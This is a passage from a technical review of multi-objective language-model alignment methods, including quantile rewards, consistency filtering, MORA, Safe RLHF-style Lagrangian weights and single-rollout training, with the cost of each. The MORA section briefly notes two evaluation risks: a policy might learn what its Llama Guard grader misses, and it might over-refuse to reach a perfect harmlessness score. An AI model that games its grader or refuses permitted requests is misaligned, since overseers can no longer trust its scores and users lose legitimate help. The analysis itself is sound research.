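With half credit, the conversion only halves and shifts a yes-or-no score, which is equivalent to doubling beta. Yes-or-no scores already share a scale, so they gain little from it.

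The formula for Z also fails. With a success rate of 50% and beta at 0.1, it would require the policy to make correct answers ten times as likely, which would give them a total probability of 5. The right constant for QRPO's version of the quantile is

Z = s · exp(1/beta) + (1 − s) · exp((1 − s)/beta),

which raises the probability of a correct answer to 0.99. The trainer has to estimate s from the stored samples. Matrenok and colleagues recommend this kind of counting when a score has fewer than about ten possible values, and the uniform formula otherwise.

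### Quantiles on several dimensions

With a reward vector, the trainer can convert each dimension to quantiles and take a weighted sum. The sum is usually not uniform, even though each converted dimension is, and its distribution depends on how the dimensions are related. For two dimensions with equal weights and beta at 0.1, the highest achievable penalised score is 0.77 if the rankings agree perfectly, 0.68 if they are independent and 0.50 if one is the reverse of the other. The base model averages 0.50 in all three cases. When the rankings are opposed, as in the locked-door example, training on the equal-weight sum cannot raise the score.

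The trainer can use the stored vectors to detect a conflict before any training, because the two sets of quantiles would look the same in all three cases if viewed separately. The trainer could rank the combined scores again to make them uniform, but if the two dimensions had nearly cancelled, this would magnify the small differences that remained.

### What InfAlign and QRPO found

The idea predates QRPO. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025), first released in December 2024, calls the half-credit version a calibrated reward. Its method prepares models for best-of-N sampling, in which a system draws several responses and shows only the highest-scoring one, and for attacks in which a user keeps trying until a model produces something harmful. It converts scores to ranks, then applies a function that emphasises either the top or the bottom ranks, and trains with Proximal Policy Optimization,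 the online algorithm that preceded GRPO.

The Google team drew 100 responses per training prompt from a version of PaLM 2. Raw reward scores were a poor guide to rank because the relation between the two varied from prompt to prompt. Calibration alone gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than earlier methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and matched them on summarising Reddit posts. The additional function raised win rates under best-of-4 sampling by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries over the best competing method. When the comparison used the worst of four responses, harmlessness improved by up to 5%. The team judged all these comparisons with a larger reward model that agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time.

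Balashankar and colleagues also compared calibration with a restricted form of GRPO that scored the same total number of responses. The two methods reached similar win rates, so ranks computed in advance did about as well as normalising within groups drawn during training. The researchers suggest that calibration could keep one reward from dominating when several are combined, but they did not test this and trained for helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

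The tests of QRPO, released in July 2025, also used one score at a time. For chat, that score was ArmoRM's final output, which already combines 19 objectives. Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL (which fits the difference between two rewards), and SimPO (which adjusts for length), training 225 models with each method. The first four rows below give length-corrected win rates on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, and the last gives the average share of test cases passed on programming problems.

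| Model and training data | QRPO | DPO | REBEL | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6 | 47.7 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8 | 39.4 | 39.5 | 47.0 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4 | 42.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 32.7 | 30.2 | 26.1 | 22.3 |

QRPO is ahead on Llama and roughly level with SimPO on Mistral. Programming suits QRPO because it can use the number of tests each program passed, while a preference pair records only which program passed more. None of the baselines was an online method, so the results don't show how QRPO would compare with GRPO.

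The best chat results needed only one stored sample per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one sample, the estimated quantile can only be 0 or 1, depending on whether the training response beat that sample, so these results provide little evidence that accurate quantiles matter. In a separate, more informative experiment, performance rose steadily with the number of stored samples when the training responses came from the base model itself. When they came from a stronger model, one to three samples were nearly enough, because most of those responses beat almost everything the base model wrote.

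### How many samples a quantile needs

Each stored sample either scores at or below the response in question or does not, so the estimated quantile is a proportion. Its standard error is

√( q · (1 − q) / N ).

| Samples per prompt | Standard error at the median | Standard error at the 90th percentile | Chance that a 95th-percentile response beats every sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 66% |
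| 16 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 44% |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 19% |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 128 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.1% |

With eight samples, an average response could easily appear to be at the 30th or the 70th percentile. Balashankar and colleagues give a stricter bound that covers all responses to a prompt at once. With 95% probability, every estimated quantile is within 0.14 of the true one for their 100 samples, but only within 0.48 for eight, which is too loose to be useful.

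These errors do less harm than their size suggests. The estimate is correct on average and QRPO's squared loss fits the average target, so the errors partly cancel across prompts in a large dataset. This helps explain how a single sample can work. A trainer who reuses stored responses for training should leave each one out of its own count. With eight samples, including it would raise the expected quantile of a median response from 0.50 to 0.56.

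The last column of the table describes an error that does not average out. An improved policy will often write responses that score higher than every stored sample, and these all get a quantile of 1. If every rollout in a GRPO group gets a quantile of 1, their advantages are zero, however much they differ in quality. At the optimum for beta = 0.1, the average response is already at the 90th percentile, so eight samples are too few to tell many of the policy's responses apart. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that quantiles become less informative as the policy improves on the base model. They suggest training in rounds, using the latest policy as the new base model and drawing new samples from it.

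### Which prompts can teach which dimension?

If every response to a prompt gets the same harmlessness score, that score adds the same amount to every weighted sum and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average. The policy then learns nothing about harmlessness from that prompt, although it may still learn about helpfulness. To save rollouts, trainers can use the stored samples to find and remove such prompts.

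A reward vector makes this check more precise than a single score does. On the locked-door prompt, the two dimensions vary in opposite directions, so with equal weights the total stays constant. A filter on the total would discard the prompt as uninformative, even though any unequal weights would produce an update. On a different prompt, the total might vary while every response is equally safe, so keeping that prompt as safety data would provide no training signal for safety.

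Filtering prompts on only a few samples each can discard many problems that the model sometimes solves. If the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, the probability of no success in eight samples is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so a filter that removes prompts with no successes would discard nearly half of such problems. A filter that removes prompts with no failures would likewise discard 43% of the problems that the model solves 90% of the time. In both cases, the figure falls to 19% with 16 samples and 3% with 32. Trainers can save computation by drawing eight samples for every prompt and drawing more only when all eight succeed or all eight fail.

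Yu and colleagues' filter on rubric prompts has this weakness because it also relied on eight responses. If the base model earns no credit on an essential criterion 10% of the time, the prompt had a 43% chance of being removed. Removal is also permanent, so a problem that the base model never solves is missing from the dataset even though the policy might be able to solve it halfway through training.

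### Keeping only pairs that agree

Stored vectors can also show which pairs of responses would train the model toward one reward dimension and away from another. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, call a preference pair reward-consistent if the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one on every dimension. No pair among A, B and C passes this test, because the more helpful response in each pair is less harmless. In HelpSteer2, 60% of pairs fail the test when it is applied to helpfulness and harmlessness.

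For a single pair, methods like DPO can only make one response more likely relative to the other, so a second objective pushes either in the same direction as the first or directly against it. Xu and colleagues prove for two multi-objective variants of DPO that the objectives avoid opposing each other on a pair if and only if the pair is consistent. The proof covers one pair at a time, so updates from different prompts may still conflict.

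Reward Consistency Sampling draws eight responses per prompt and adds the two already in the dataset, which makes 45 possible pairs. From the consistent pairs, it keeps the one with the largest gap, either in the weighted sum of all scores or, when the objectives are trained one after another, in the newest objective. With two dimensions and no ties, a prompt has no consistent pair only if the dimensions rank its responses in exactly opposite orders. More samples make that less likely, and the share of prompts without a usable pair fell as the number of samples rose from 2 to 16.

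In the following experiment, a Llama 3 model already trained for harmlessness was then trained for helpfulness on different versions of the UltraFeedback dataset. Harmlessness is the share of safe responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and helpfulness is the win rate against the model before either stage of training.

| Pairs used for helpfulness training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
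|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| Original dataset | 56.5 | 72.3 |
| Only its inconsistent pairs | 43.1 | 74.1 |
| Only its consistent pairs | 91.0 | 43.4 |
| Newly sampled consistent pairs | 84.4 | 71.1 |

Filtering the existing pairs protected harmlessness but lost most of the gain in helpfulness, perhaps because too little data remained. Sampling new pairs recovered nearly all of that gain but lowered harmlessness by 6 points. The consistency rule provided much of the protection. In a similar experiment on HelpSteer2, dropping the rule but still choosing the largest helpfulness gap lowered harmlessness from 84.2% to 70.0% and raised helpfulness from 62.9% to 69.6%. Adding back 5% to 10% of slightly inconsistent pairs also improved helpfulness and reduced harmlessness only slightly.

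All of this training used stored preference pairs rather than online rollouts. GRPO learns from every rollout in a group and has no step for discarding inconsistent pairs, so the results do not directly apply to it.

### Rewriting prompts to carry several intents

Selection can only choose among responses that the base model already writes. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (May 2026) argued that the prompt itself often sets the limit. They drew 16, 32 and 64 responses per prompt for harmful requests and for ordinary ones. On the harmful requests, over 30% of responses got the lowest helpfulness score, and drawing more responses didn't change this. Drawing more also didn't help when they trained on the best and worst responses. When they trained both objectives together, helpfulness was 54.4% with 16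 samples and 54.3% with 64.

The training result is the better evidence. The distribution of scores should look the same at 16 and 64 samples, since both estimate the same distribution. Part of the conflict between helpfulness and safety also comes from the scoring instructions. Under them, the judge rates helpfulness without regard to danger, so a plain refusal of a harmful request must score badly. OpenAI's safe-completion training reduced the same conflict by giving credit for safe alternatives.

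Huang and colleagues change the prompts instead. Their method, MORA, starts with harmful requests on which the model's average helpfulness is below 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. It then proceeds as follows:

1. A language model merges each harmful request with a randomly chosen harmless one, in four different wordings. In one example, a user asks how to get a legally parked car towed and then asks about a technique in cognitive behavioural therapy.
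2. The model being trained answers each wording eight times. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, marks each answer safe or unsafe, and a 27-billion-parameter reward model scores its quality.
3. The method drops any wording whose eight answers are all safe or all unsafe.
4. From the remaining wordings, it keeps the one with the largest gap between the best safe answer and the worst unsafe one. Those two answers become a preference pair for DPO.

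Merging prompts makes it possible to score well on both dimensions at once. Suppose the locked-door prompt also included a question about oiling a stiff hinge. A response that explained how to oil the hinge and recommended a locksmith for the door might score (1, 1), which beats both B and C. On the original prompt, though, every gain in helpfulness still reduces harmlessness. MORA teaches the model to refuse one part of a request and answer the rest.

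The paper doesn't report the total computation, but the procedure implies a minimum. It produced 5,856 pairs, each chosen from 32 responses, so it had to generate about 187,000 responses and score them with two models. The initial screening and the discarded prompts add to that. Reward Consistency Sampling needs about 160,000 responses for the 20,000 prompts in its two-objective experiment. MORA's filter also has the small-sample problem. It has a 43% chance of dropping a wording that draws an unsafe answer 10% of the time, so the surviving prompts are disproportionately ones that the model often answers unsafely.

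Huang and colleagues did not use Reward Consistency Sampling as a baseline, but a rough comparison is possible because both papers start from the same Llama 3 model and report identical results for ordinary DPO.

| Training data | Trained together: harmless / helpful | Trained in sequence: harmless / helpful / truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 56.2 / 71.1 | 52.7 / 70.9 / 67.0 |
| Reward Consistency Sampling | 96.3 / 77.0 | 86.3 / 75.5 / 67.0 |
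| MORA | 96.5 / 79.1 | 99.7 / 76.6 / 72.5 |

When the objectives are trained together, MORA scores 2 points higher on helpfulness and barely higher on harmlessness. The paper reports a gain of 4.6% over the strongest baseline, using a printed average of 86.67 for MORA, but the two scores it lists average 87.8, which would make the gain 5.8 points. When the objectives are trained in sequence, MORA's advantage is much larger, and most of it is in harmlessness.

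The harmlessness figures may overstate MORA's harmlessness. Llama Guard selected its training pairs and graded the AdvBench test, so a policy that had learned what the classifier misses would score well on both. Xu and colleagues used other reward models to choose their pairs. AdvBench also contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused anything remotely sensitive would get a perfect score. None of the benchmarks tests the mixed requests that MORA trains on. The paper illustrates that skill with an example in which the trained model balances a chemical equation but declines to explain how to build a bomb.

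## Can the weights be set before training?

Developers can also use the stored reward vectors to choose weights. They can state a requirement, such as making the trained model safer than the base model by some margin, and then calculate the weight that meets it.

### Stating a requirement instead of a weight

With r for helpfulness and g for harmlessness, the constrained problem is to maximise

E_p[r] − beta · KL(p ‖ p_base), subject to E_p[g] − E_base[g] ≥ b,

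where the averages run over prompts as well as responses, and b is the required gain over the base model. Stating the requirement as a gain gets round the arbitrary zero points of reward models, which may differ from prompt to prompt. The policy and the base model answer the same prompts, so the zero points cancel when we subtract one average from the other. They would not cancel if we required a fixed score.

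To turn the requirement into a reward, we put a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, on harmlessness:

L(p, λ) = E_p[r + λ · h] − beta · KL(p ‖ p_base), with h = g − E_base[g] − b.

The average of h is positive if the policy exceeds the required gain and negative if it falls short. Since E_base[g] and b are constants, maximising L for a fixed λ is ordinary training on a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on helpfulness and λ on harmlessness. The policy misses the requirement if λ is too low, and gives up helpfulness for more harmlessness than required if λ is too high.

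### Safe RLHF adjusts the weight during training

Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University introduced this approach to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and for harm. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model, which gives harmful responses high scores, on the harm rankings. They required cost to stay under a fixed limit, so the cost model needed a meaningful zero point. Crowdworkers therefore also labelled each response safe or harmful, and the training loss pushed the cost of safe responses below zero and that of harmful ones above it.

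The team first required every response to stay within the limit. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost. The second raises λ if the average cost of recent rollouts is over the limit and lowers it if the average is under.

Three rounds of this training reduced the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 53.08% to 2.45% by crowdworkers' labels. Human judges also found the model more helpful. Adjusting λ accounts for only part of the improvement, because each round also used new preference data and newly retrained reward and cost models, and the later rounds added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model.

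Dai and colleagues tested the adjustment more directly by training with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of at most 0.5 or at least 5 improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjusted weight. In theory, some fixed weight should do as well, because the best policy under the constraint is also the best policy for one particular weight. The right weight may have fallen between the ones they tried. The path taken during training may also matter when training stops short of the optimum.

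### Why the adjustment can oscillate

The policy and λ respond to each other with a delay. While λ is too low, the policy becomes more harmful, the average cost rises and λ climbs. By the time the policy has reacted, λ may be too high, and the policy becomes overcautious until λ comes down again.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses a simple problem to show that such cycles can persist. One variable, x, is adjusted to raise the product x · y while the other, y, is adjusted to lower it, and the solution is x = y = 0. If both change at once with step size α, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), so they spiral outwards. Averaging over all the steps can still give a good answer, but developers deploy the last model rather than an average of all the models.

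The KL penalty stabilises the policy but not λ. In a second toy problem, with two responses and a KL penalty, the standard updates still failed to settle. The proposed remedy updates λ using twice the current gradient minus the previous one, so that λ slows down before it overshoots. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this version met the safety constraint, while the standard version ended up less safe. However, Li and colleagues chose large step sizes to destabilise the standard version, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary runs oscillate. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes two more algorithms, both with convergence guarantees.

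Adjusting λ also takes a lot of compute, since every change depends on fresh rollouts from the current policy. Some variants use even more because they train the policy almost to its optimum before each change.

### The weight as the minimum of a dual function

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, from a team at the University of Pennsylvania, finds λ before training starts. Putting the combined reward r + λ · h into the formula for the highest achievable penalised score, and averaging over prompts x, gives the dual function:

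D(λ) = beta · E_x[ ln E_base[ exp((r + λ · h)/beta) ] ].

D(λ) is the highest value that L can reach for a given λ, and the formula involves only the base model's responses.

The right weight is the λ that makes D smallest. If a policy meets the requirement, its average h is zero or more, so L is at least as large as its penalised helpfulness. D(λ) is at least as large as L, so for every λ it is an upper limit on the penalised helpfulness of any policy that meets the requirement. The lowest of these limits is the most informative.

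For each policy, L is a straight line as a function of λ. D is the highest of these lines at each λ, so it is convex and a downhill search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The slope of D at λ is the average of h under the best policy for that λ, which is that policy's harmlessness gain minus b. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the policy gains exactly b and the term λ · h averages zero. Its penalised helpfulness then equals the upper limit, so no compliant policy can do better.

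If the slope is zero or positive at λ = 0, training on helpfulness alone meets the requirement and the right weight is zero. The argument also assumes that some policy can exceed the requirement. If no policy can meet it, D keeps falling as λ grows and has no minimum.

To estimate the slope from stored scores, the trainer gives each response a weight proportional to exp((r + λ · g)/beta), scaled so that the weights for each prompt sum to one. The predicted harmlessness gain is the weighted average of g minus the plain average. If the gain is below b, the trainer must raise λ. The search uses only stored numbers, so the trainer can repeat it for other values of b and beta without sampling again.

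### The locked-door example

Suppose beta is 1 and we require a harmlessness gain of 0.3. The scores of the three responses are (2, −1) for A, (1, 0) for B and (0, 1) for C, and the base model's average harmlessness is 0. The exponential factors are exp(2 − λ) for A, exp(1) for B and exp(λ) for C.

| λ | A | B | C | Mean helpfulness | Mean harmlessness | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.58 | −0.58 | 1.31 |
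| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.32 | −0.32 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 1.47 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The dual function D is lowest at λ = 1.47, where harmlessness has risen by the required 0.3. Mean helpfulness is 0.70, compared with 1.58 without the constraint and 1.00 in the base model. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.07 leaves 0.63, which equals the minimum of D.

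The weight λ also measures how much a stricter requirement would reduce the best achievable penalised helpfulness. Raising b by 0.01 would lower it by about 0.015, which is λ times the increase in b. A developer who finds that loss too large can relax the requirement before training.

### MoCAN and PECAN

The Pennsylvania team turned the calculation into two training methods. The first, MoCAN, assumes that reward models for helpfulness and safety already exist:

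1. Sample responses to a set of prompts from the base model and score each one for helpfulness and safety.
2. Average the safety scores to estimate E_base[g], then subtract this average and b from each score to get h.
3. Find the λ that minimises the estimated dual function, allowing only values of zero or more.
4. Take pairs of responses and label one of each pair as preferred, using the Bradley–Terry probabilities for the combined score r + λ · g.
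5. Train the policy on these labelled pairs with DPO.

Step 5 trains on fixed pairs instead of online rollouts. In principle, a trainer could use the same λ as a fixed weight in GRPO, because the first three steps do not depend on the training algorithm.

PECAN is for developers who have human comparisons but no reward models. It first uses DPO to train one policy on the helpfulness comparisons and another on the safety comparisons. It then replaces each missing reward score with beta times the logarithm of the trained policy's probability for the response divided by the base model's, which the closed-form optimum allows. In the experiments, PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN, which the team attributes to these log-probabilities predicting human preferences less reliably than the reward models did.

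### Predicted and measured gains

The Pennsylvania team tested MoCAN on the same starting model as Safe RLHF. They used Safe RLHF's reward and cost models as the scorers and made safety the only constraint. They drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, set beta to 0.1 and calculated λ for eight safety margins. They then trained a model with each λ and measured its safety gain on test prompts.

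| λ | Predicted safety gain | Measured gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions lie within the measured interval, the last at its edge, and in the other two cases the model was safer than predicted. A developer could therefore have used the stored scores to choose among these trade-offs without training eight models. But the same cost model made the predictions, guided the training and measured the results, so the table shows that training changed the cost model's scores as predicted. It does not show how much safer people would find the responses.

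The match is surprising because, by Matrenok and colleagues' calculation, 128 responses should be far too few at this beta. The safety scores evidently vary by several points, so the exponential weighting must fall almost entirely on one stored response per prompt. The predicted gain is then close to the gain from picking the best of 128 responses. If so, training moved the policy about as far as best-of-128 selection would have, and the theoretical optimum may lie further away.

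The estimate of λ depended more on the number of responses per prompt than on the number of prompts. It stabilized at about 600 prompts for reasonably large margins, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict requirements.

As a separate check, the team had GPT-4-turbo compare each trained model's answers with the base model's. At any given level of helpfulness, MoCAN had the best safety win rate of the methods tested, including Safe RLHF. But the team tested only one Safe RLHF model, a released one that its developers had trained with a different algorithm on a much larger dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixing λ in advance. The same differences affect the comparison of running times. MoCAN took about 15 hours per model on one GPU, and the team guessed 40 to 60 hours for Safe RLHF, whose developers had published no figure.

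Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, tested the same dual function without training the policy. They calculated λ by binary search, then used the combined score to pick the best of several responses from a frozen model. On two 3-billion-parameter models and one 8-billion-parameter model, the calculated weight met the cost limit. Lower weights exceeded the limit, and higher weights met it but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Safe RLHF still gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness in their comparison, which did not include MoCAN.

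GPT-4o-mini rated responses almost the same whether they were picked with λ at zero, at the calculated value or well above it. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings were strongly correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated scoring models), and Chittepu and colleagues conclude that it merges the two into a general impression of quality. That would explain the result, but it is also possible that changing λ shifts the dedicated models' scores while making little difference that anyone would notice in the responses.

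### Where the calculation can go wrong

The reliability of the calculated weight depends on the accuracy of the scores used to compute it. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* proves that inaccurate safety scores can make the true gain fall short of b by an amount proportional to the scores' typical error on the base model's responses. The bound loosens as the policy moves away from the base model. If the policy wrote only responses from the 1% that the base model produces least often, the part of the bound that depends on the policy would be ten times as large as if the policy had not moved. Errors could be concentrated in those responses and barely raise the average error on base samples.

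The stored samples must also include the responses that matter. In the locked-door example, suppose the samples were half A and half B, with no refusals. The estimated base harmlessness would be −0.5, and the calculation would return λ = 2.39, because it could raise harmlessness only by replacing A with B. Training with that weight would actually raise harmlessness by 0.71 and cut helpfulness to 0.29. This matches the team's finding that small samples give weights that are too high. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the error in λ shrinks as prompts and responses increase, but their bound contains factors that grow exponentially with 1/beta, so it is of little practical use at a beta of 0.1.

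Setting the weights in advance also assumes that training reaches the optimal policy. Li and colleagues object that a neural network may be unable to reach it. If training with λ = 1.47 moved the policy only as far as the optimum for beta = 2, harmlessness would rise by 0.15, half the required gain. Safe RLHF would detect the shortfall because it measures the cost of actual rollouts, and it would keep raising λ. A weight fixed in advance isn't adjusted during training, so the developer has to check the trained model and may have to train again. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that even Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the finished model meets its limit. That paper uses a statistical framework to provide guarantees that hold with a chosen probability.

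Even if all these assumptions hold, the requirement covers only the average. A policy that gains 1.0 on half its prompts and loses 0.4 on the other half has an average gain of 0.3 and passes. In the locked-door example, the compliant policy still gives the full lock-picking lesson 19% of the time. The average also depends on the mix of prompts, so Chittepu and colleagues warn that λ may be wrong if users send different prompts from those in the calibration set. They suggest recalculating it on many resamples of that set and using one of the higher values, though they have not analysed how well this works.

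*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that λ may need tuning for individual prompts. It replaces this multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit, so it too can miss individual bad responses. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) instead sets a constraint for each training example. To teach a model when to call a software tool, for example, it requires the correct action's log-probability to be above one threshold and each incorrect action's to be below another. These constraints control what the model learns from those examples, but the model can still fail on new prompts.

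### Several constraints at once

With several safety criteria, λ becomes a list of weights, one per criterion, and these are the only unknowns in the search. The dual function remains convex. The best weights are unique unless some combination of the safety scores is the same for every response to a prompt. When scores nearly duplicate each other, as ProbeRM's clarity and compliance heads do, the search could determine their total weight well but not how to split it between them.

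Several requirements can also be impossible to meet together. If we wanted the locked-door policy to gain 0.3 on both helpfulness and harmlessness while maximising some third score, no policy would qualify, because the first two scores always add up to 1. The estimated dual function would then fall without limit, so the developer could detect the problem before training. The same thing can happen with a small sample even if the requirements can be met, because the sample may contain no responses that are good enough.

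The experiments cover less than the theory does. The Pennsylvania team tested only one constraint, citing a lack of suitable datasets for more. Li and colleagues proved their results for any number of constraints but also tested only one. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) sets thresholds on several rewards, but it steers a fixed model as it generates text, and it treats an iterative search for the weights as too computationally demanding at that stage. Agnihotri reports training with three objectives on an assistant task using MOPO, an iterative method for training under thresholds. Neither tests several weights calculated once and then fixed throughout training.

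## What does precomputation cost, and when does it save samples?

Sampling from the base model takes computation before fine-tuning begins. Trainers make up for this computation only if the stored scores let them draw fewer rollouts later.

### A simple cost account

For P prompts, N stored responses per prompt and K reward dimensions, preparation costs

P · N · (g + K · s),

where g is the cost of generating one response and s is the cost of one scoring pass. With 7,500 prompts, 8 responses each and two separate reward models, the trainer generates 60,000 responses and runs 120,000 scoring passes. A reward model with several heads would halve the number of passes. Preparation involves no gradients, so it can run on ordinary inference software and be split across any machines that are free.

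An online rollout costs g + K · s + t, where t is the cost of training on it. Generation tends to be the largest part. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) calls generation a major contributor to training cost at every model size it considers, and *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) says generation often costs more than the gradient updates.

Suppose that training makes E passes over the prompts, and that stored values let the trainer draw one rollout per prompt on each pass instead of G. This avoids E · (G − 1) rollouts per prompt, so preparation pays for itself if

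N · (g + K · s) < E · (G − 1) · (g + K · s + t).

Adding reward dimensions raises both sides, so it has little effect on the comparison. If we ignore t, the condition is N < E · (G − 1). Storing eight samples is not worthwhile for one pass with two rollouts per prompt, because it saves only one rollout. It saves about as many rollouts as it uses samples for one pass with eight rollouts per prompt, and far more over 25 passes with two.

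Stored scores can also be reused in every later run that starts from the same base model, so a developer who plans eight runs with different weights saves eight times as many rollouts as in a single run, for the same preparation. All of this assumes that one rollout with a stored value improves the policy as much as a group of G rollouts, and only experiments can test that assumption.

### How A*-PO trains with one rollout per prompt

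Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, proposed a method called A*-PO that makes this trade. It uses the closed-form optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Taking logarithms of that formula gives, for every response y to a prompt x,

beta · ln(p_opt(y)/p_base(y)) = r(y) − V(x), with V(x) = beta · ln E_base[exp(r/beta)].

V(x) is the highest penalised score that any policy can reach on the prompt. The right-hand side is called the optimal advantage. The method works as follows:

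1. Draw N responses to each training prompt from the base model and score each one 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not.
2. Estimate V(x) by replacing the average over the base model with the average over these N responses.
3. At each training step, draw one rollout per prompt from the current policy and score it.
4. Adjust the policy to reduce the squared error ( beta · ln(p/p_base) − (r − V) )², then return to step 3.

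If the values are exact, the optimal policy has zero error on every response, so the trainer can compare a single rollout with the stored value instead of with other rollouts. Suppose two of a prompt's eight stored responses are correct. With beta at 0.5, the estimated value is 0.48, so a correct rollout has an advantage of 0.52 and an incorrect one has an advantage of −0.48.

The experiments depart from this derivation by using a beta of 0.5 to estimate the values and 0.001 in the squared error. Taken literally, the correct rollout in the example would have to become e^520 times as likely as under the base model, which is impossible when a quarter of the base model's answers are already correct. The gradient of the squared error gives a better picture of what the stored value does:

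2 · beta · ( beta · ln(p/p_base) − r + V ) · ∇ ln p.

With beta at 0.001, the first term in the brackets is small unless the policy has moved very far. The update then raises or lowers a rollout's probability in proportion to r − V, so V acts as an ordinary baseline. If the rollouts come from the current policy, subtracting the same baseline from the reward of every rollout of a prompt doesn't change the average update. An inaccurate V then makes training noisier but doesn't systematically push it in the wrong direction. A*-PO makes only two updates per batch, so its rollouts come from nearly the current policy.

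### Results on MATH

Brantley and colleagues used four H100 GPUs to train three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 7,500 high-school competition problems from the MATH dataset. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. REBEL is an earlier regression method that compares two rollouts of the same prompt. A*-PO's time includes preparation.

| Method | Hours | Peak GPU memory | MATH500 accuracy | Mean of three other tests |
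|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 62.8 | 30.9 |
| PPO | 20.5 | 93% | 74.4 | 40.1 |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 78% | 73.2 | 41.1 |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 99% | 74.6 | 42.1 |
| A*-PO | 11.0 | 77% | 76.2 | 41.7 |

A*-PO took just over half as long as GRPO and PPO at similar or slightly better accuracy. It also took about half as long as GRPO on the two smaller models. In a test with responses of up to 16,384 tokens, it took 49 hours, compared with 90 for GRPO and 88 for PPO. The three methods' average accuracies in that test were within a point of each other.

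We can calculate the number of rollouts from the hyperparameters. All methods made 25 passes over the prompts. GRPO drew two rollouts per prompt on each pass, or 375,000 in total. A*-PO drew 187,500 during training and 60,000 beforehand, about a third fewer in total. Its running time was 45% lower than GRPO's, partly because it trained on half as many responses.

However, some of GRPO's running time is not due to the number of samples. REBEL also drew two rollouts per prompt but finished 5.5 hours sooner than GRPO because it processed both in one update, which used more memory. A*-PO took 25% less time than REBEL.

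GRPO is also weak with only two rollouts per problem. With a right-or-wrong reward, a pair produces an update only if one rollout is right and the other wrong. If the policy solves a problem 75% of the time, 38% of pairs would contain both outcomes, compared with 90% of groups of eight. GRPO with eight rollouts would take more compute per pass but might need fewer passes or reach higher accuracy. So we can't tell from this experiment how A*-PO compares with GRPO as people usually run it.

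*BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a later method that also stores base-model scores and then draws one rollout per prompt. Qwen3-4B, trained this way on 17,398 mathematics problems, averaged 47.3% on seven benchmarks after 8.3 hours, compared with 47.1% after 15.5 hours for eight-rollout GRPO. Adding the method to two variants of GRPO also roughly halved the time but lowered accuracy by 0.9 and 2.1 points.

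Both methods drew 512 rollouts and took a little over three minutes per step. BASIS finished sooner because it stopped after 150 steps, while GRPO ran for 300. Without GRPO's accuracy at step 150, we can't tell how much of the second half of its run was necessary. The hours also cover only online training. BASIS drew 76,800 fewer online rollouts than GRPO, or 4.4 per prompt, so generating five or more stored samples per prompt would cancel that saving for a single run. GRPO made only about 1.1 passes over the prompts, so there were few rollouts to save.

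### How many stored samples are enough?

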